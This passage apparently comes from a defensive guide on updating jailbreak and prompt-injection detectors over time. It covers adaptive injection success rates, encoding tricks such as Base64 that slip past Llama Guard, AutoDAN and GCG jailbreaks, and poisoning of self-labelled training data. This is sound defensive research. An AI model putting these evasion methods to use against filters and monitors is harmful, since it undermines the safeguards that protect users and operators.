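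Chen and colleagues show that a fixed set of attacks reveals little about an attacker who adapts. The injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model, when replayed word for word. When a program rewrote each failed injection using the model's reaction, with up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2.

### Noticing attacks unlike any before

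Self-labelling fails when an attack looks nothing like the training data. Piet and colleagues tested their self-updating detector on two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically, AutoDAN and GCG. It caught 9% of AutoDAN's prompts and 12% of GCG's. If GCG had appeared in real traffic, 88% of its prompts would have entered the next week's training data labelled as harmless.

Their second method, *active monitoring*, ignores wording and checks what a prompt does:

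1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question inside it. It gets this right 95% of the time.
3. The system puts ten other harmful questions into the same jailbreak, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

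The different kinds of harm matter because a test model sometimes ignores the new question and answers the original one. All ten answers then contain the same kind of harm, and the score stays at one.

With false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. It was clearly worse than the self-updating detector on ordinary jailbreaks. But among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of those from AutoDAN and 79% of those from GCG, while the self-updating detector caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring needs no training, so it isn't subject to forgetting.

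It detects attacks only after they have worked, and a false alarm rate of 1% would give the retailer 40,000 wrong reports a quarter. The retailer would also have to replace the moderation tool, since a refund that breaks the rules contains no offensive language. The retailer could start by extracting the customer's wording from refunds that a later audit rejects, then try that wording on a test copy of the assistant with ten other forbidden requests, such as a free upgrade or another customer's address. That would be few enough cases to check by hand.

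In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) look for unfamiliar prompts before the model answers. They worked with Transurban, a toll road operator whose customer assistant is much like the retailer's. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, blocked 72% of their plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64, a simple text encoding. Their filter turns each prompt into a list of numbers and measures its distance from typical safe and typical unsafe prompts. A prompt that is far from both triggers an update to a small part of the filter.

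This recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. The filter then needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against each new attack, although one attack took 38. These steps measure computation and don't include the days people spend noticing and confirming an attack. The researchers had also used jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts during training. A shop that launches a new product will receive plenty of unfamiliar questions from honest customers, which could set off false alarms.

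Some alarms need several attacks before they can give a result. The guarantees in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) require 12 consecutive observations of the new source, though the detector still works to some extent with fewer. The guarantees don't cover an attacker who watches the detector and switches methods to confuse it.

### Keeping protection against old attacks

The method in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* limits how much protection against old attacks a model loses when it trains on a new one. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

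$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's average loss on attacked inputs, $h(x)$ lists the model's scores for the possible labels, and $C(x_i)$ contains every altered version of input $x_i$ that the attack allows. The penalty is the furthest the attack can move the scores, averaged over $m$ inputs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

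The justification is a bound on how much worse a model can do against one attack than against another. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the average furthest movements under two attacks. With high probability,

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le M(d_1 + d_2) + D,$$

where $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ allows for sampling error. Training on the new attack makes $\mathcal{L}_2$ small. If neither attack can move the scores far, $\mathcal{L}_1$ can't be much larger. But the bound limits only the gap between the two losses. A model that gave every input the same scores would have no gap at all and would be useless, so $\lambda$ can't be too high.

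The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The model first learned to resist small changes spread over the picture. Three more attacks followed one at a time: bending the picture slightly, changing every pixel by a tiny amount, and shifting the colours. Training on the bending attack cut accuracy against the first attack from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty, and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it.

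The next table shows the results after all four attacks. "Worst case" is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly whichever attack is used.

| Training at each update | Accuracy against bending | Worst case | Hours for the last update | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 25.8% | 19.2% | 4.2 | 27.9 |
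| A mix of all known attacks | 44.8% | 29.4% | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| A mix of all known attacks, with penalty | 58.5% | 34.9% | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| The most damaging known attack for each picture | 57.5% | 36.0% | 8.5 | 26.8 |

The penalty helped in both comparisons, but training on old attacks again helped more. A team that does only one of the two should keep its old attacks and train on them. Training on the most damaging attack for each picture, without any penalty, gave a slightly better worst case than the recommended method for the same total time.

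The recommended method recovers faster from new attacks. Its last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, and most of its extra hours go into the first training run, before any new attack appears. The penalty also helps before the update. For a model trained only on the first attack, it raised accuracy under the bending attack from 2.1% to 48.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about two points.

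Training a new model from scratch on all four attacks took 61 hours and reached a worst-case accuracy of 37.4%. On two other image datasets, training from scratch beat updating, and the researchers leave open which is better in general. Even the best of these models fails on more than 60% of images in the worst case, far above a 10% error limit. The attacks also came from published research in a fixed order, so no attacker was responding to the updates.

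An improvement in a model's average performance can hide the return of old attacks. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term *negative flip* for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The rate of negative flips was often about as large as the overall gain in accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) likewise found that some attacks that fail against the old model succeed against its supposedly more robust successor.

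For the retailer, this means comparing the two detectors example by example. Suppose the old one caught 180 of 200 stored injections and the new one catches 186, including 14 that the old one missed. The new one then misses eight that the old one caught. If all eight use hidden text, the team shouldn't release the update, even though recall rose from 90% to 93%.

### What routine retraining did to evasion

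An update might also hurt attackers who have studied the old model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) revises a 2023 study that tested this on detectors of malicious network traffic. The researchers retrained three detectors every day on a random sample of all the data so far, without adding any examples of evasion. Their simulated attacker knew everything about one day's detector and used that knowledge on the same day, a day later or two days later.

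Without an attack, all three detectors were more than 99% accurate. These are the results for PGD, a standard attack that uses the detector's gradients:

| Detector | Accuracy, same day | One day later | Two days later | Recall, two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Linear classifier | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

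The attacker's knowledge lost most of its value within a day. elShehaby and Matrawy explain that retraining moves the boundary between harmless and malicious traffic, so changes fitted to the old boundary no longer point in the right direction. Recovery was incomplete, and two days later the simple neural network still missed 14% of malicious traffic, compared with almost none before the attack.

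The test lasted three days and used traffic that researchers had staged in 2018. The simulated attacker changed the detector's input features directly, which an outsider normally can't do. elShehaby and Matrawy don't expect retraining to affect attackers who pad their packets with random bytes, as Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi did in 2024, because padding doesn't depend on the detector's gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy also consider these crude attacks the most practical, though they don't work reliably.

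Later work on malware is less hopeful. *REPLICANT* reports that evasion rose from almost zero to about 20% when detectors trained to resist disguised malware were then updated for drift. elShehaby and Matrawy later developed a method that adds detected evasion attempts to the training data. Routine retraining can make an attacker's knowledge out of date, but a team would need to test this on its own detector before relying on it as a defence.

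### Choosing how to update

Retraining on a fixed schedule handles change too slow to set off an alarm. How often to retrain depends on how fast the data change. In *DRIFT* (2026), detectors of malware-generated web addresses soon became unreliable even after retraining. Their errors rose quickly within one or two years, so an annual update wouldn't be enough. In Piet and colleagues' work on jailbreaks, monthly retraining was as good as weekly. The team can find its own interval by training on old data and checking how many weeks pass before the miss rate exceeds the limit.

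Updating only on a schedule is too slow for a sudden change, and attackers who work out the date of the monthly update can start a new method the day after. *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (2026), which is about mobile networks, not attacks, found gradual decline on three of four networks and a sharp drop on the other. It recommends adding a drift alarm to any schedule. The retailer could retrain monthly and whenever staff confirm a new method, the miss rate on a checked sample passes 10%, or the provider changes the underlying model.

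The retailer sees too few attacks to safely use the detector's own verdicts as labels. Staff can instead label everything the detector flags, a random sample of what it passes, and every refund that an audit rejects. Automatic labels make more sense for a provider that sees many thousands of attacks a week, but even that provider needs careful human labels for the first month.

A filter in front of a language model is usually quicker to change than the model itself. According to Piet and colleagues, retraining a leading model is so expensive that its safety training can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues' filter for injections has 0.8 billion parameters and detected injections better than all the leading models they tested. It costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages to run, compared with 19 to 181 dollars for those models. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense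 against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that stores safety rules learned from past attacks and gives them to the model with each request, without changing the filter or the model.

A separate filter can help even when the model already recognises the attack. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model had flagged it when asked only to look for attacks. Changing the model becomes worthwhile when a filter can't stop an attack without also blocking many honest customers. A new model then needs testing against all the old attacks, because it may refuse some that used to work and obey others that used to fail.

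### Signs that updating has gone wrong

Attackers can add to the retraining data, sometimes without meaning to. If the retailer's detector had labelled its own training data, the 42 product-review injections it missed would have trained it to classify fake refund policies as harmless. An attacker who understood this could send many mild versions of a trick, then the real ones after the next update.

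A detector that learns from bad labels raises fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement. To check, the team can test each update on a few hundred hand-labelled attacks that never enter the training data. If recall on these attacks and the number of alarms both fall, the detector is probably learning from bad labels. Another sign is that a handful of accounts supply much of the new data labelled harmless. The team should then restore the previous detector, remove those accounts' data and retrain, which requires having kept old versions of both the detector and the data.

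Old attacks return when a team deletes its oldest training data because the dataset has grown too large. The self-updating detector in Piet and colleagues' study kept all its training data, and they warn that this becomes resource-intensive over several years. A less demanding rule is to keep some examples of every confirmed attack method and delete only near-copies. If a method comes back within weeks of an update, the team should run the stored examples through the detectors from before and after the update before assuming that attackers have improved the method.

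An unrevised profile is harder to spot because it causes no obvious failure. Signs include a growing share of confirmed attacks that fit no entry, forecasts that are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, and trends still marked "rising" based on last year's counts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the underlying imbalance, in which attackers learn from each failed attempt but most defences are not improved using the attacks they block. Every entry needs a named reviewer and a date for its next review.

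### Revising and retiring entries

The following rules are untested suggestions, but having some rules in advance stops a team from rewriting the profile to suit its latest results.

| What happens | Change to the profile |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm a new method from raw logs, or a victim or provider reports one with a date | Open an entry, or add the report to an existing one; leave first use against the own system blank until the logs show it |
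| The 95% interval for the ratio of two quarters' rates excludes 1 | Change the trend, after checking for bursts and detector updates |
| The detector changes | Split the use rate at that date and record the new recall |
| A defence goes live | Add the date under preceding events and measure the success rate again |
| The underlying model changes | Mark all success rates as out of date until new tests are done |
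| A method returns | Reopen the old entry and record the gap |
| Nobody has reviewed an entry for two quarters | Lower its confidence by one level |
| A method is missing for at least 26 weeks, and at least three sightings would have been expected | Mark it dormant |
| The system no longer has the part that the method attacks | Retire the entry |

Requiring three expected sightings makes the team less likely to mistake a rare method for an abandoned one. If attempts arrive independently and the team expects $\mu$ of them, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\mu}$, which is 5% for $\mu = 3$. Suppose a method used to appear in the logs 0.5 times per million requests, and the assistant handles 4 million requests a quarter. The team would expect two sightings a quarter, so there is a 14% chance of seeing none in a quarter even if nothing has changed. Over two quarters it would expect four, and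 the chance of seeing none falls to 2%, so the team can mark the method dormant if it hasn't appeared by then.

When a method goes dormant, the team drops it from the quarterly ranking but keeps its defence in place and its stored examples in the test set. To test whether the defence is why attackers gave up the method, the team can have the filter log attempts without blocking them on a small share of traffic, as long as staff approve every refund there. A rise in attempts would show that the defence had been keeping attackers away.

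The retailer should retire an attack method from the profile only when it can no longer work. For example, if the retailer stops letting the assistant read web pages, injections in product reviews can't reach it, and the entry can move to an archive with the date and the reason. The entry should return to the profile the day someone restores web access, so the checklist for new features should include checking the archive.
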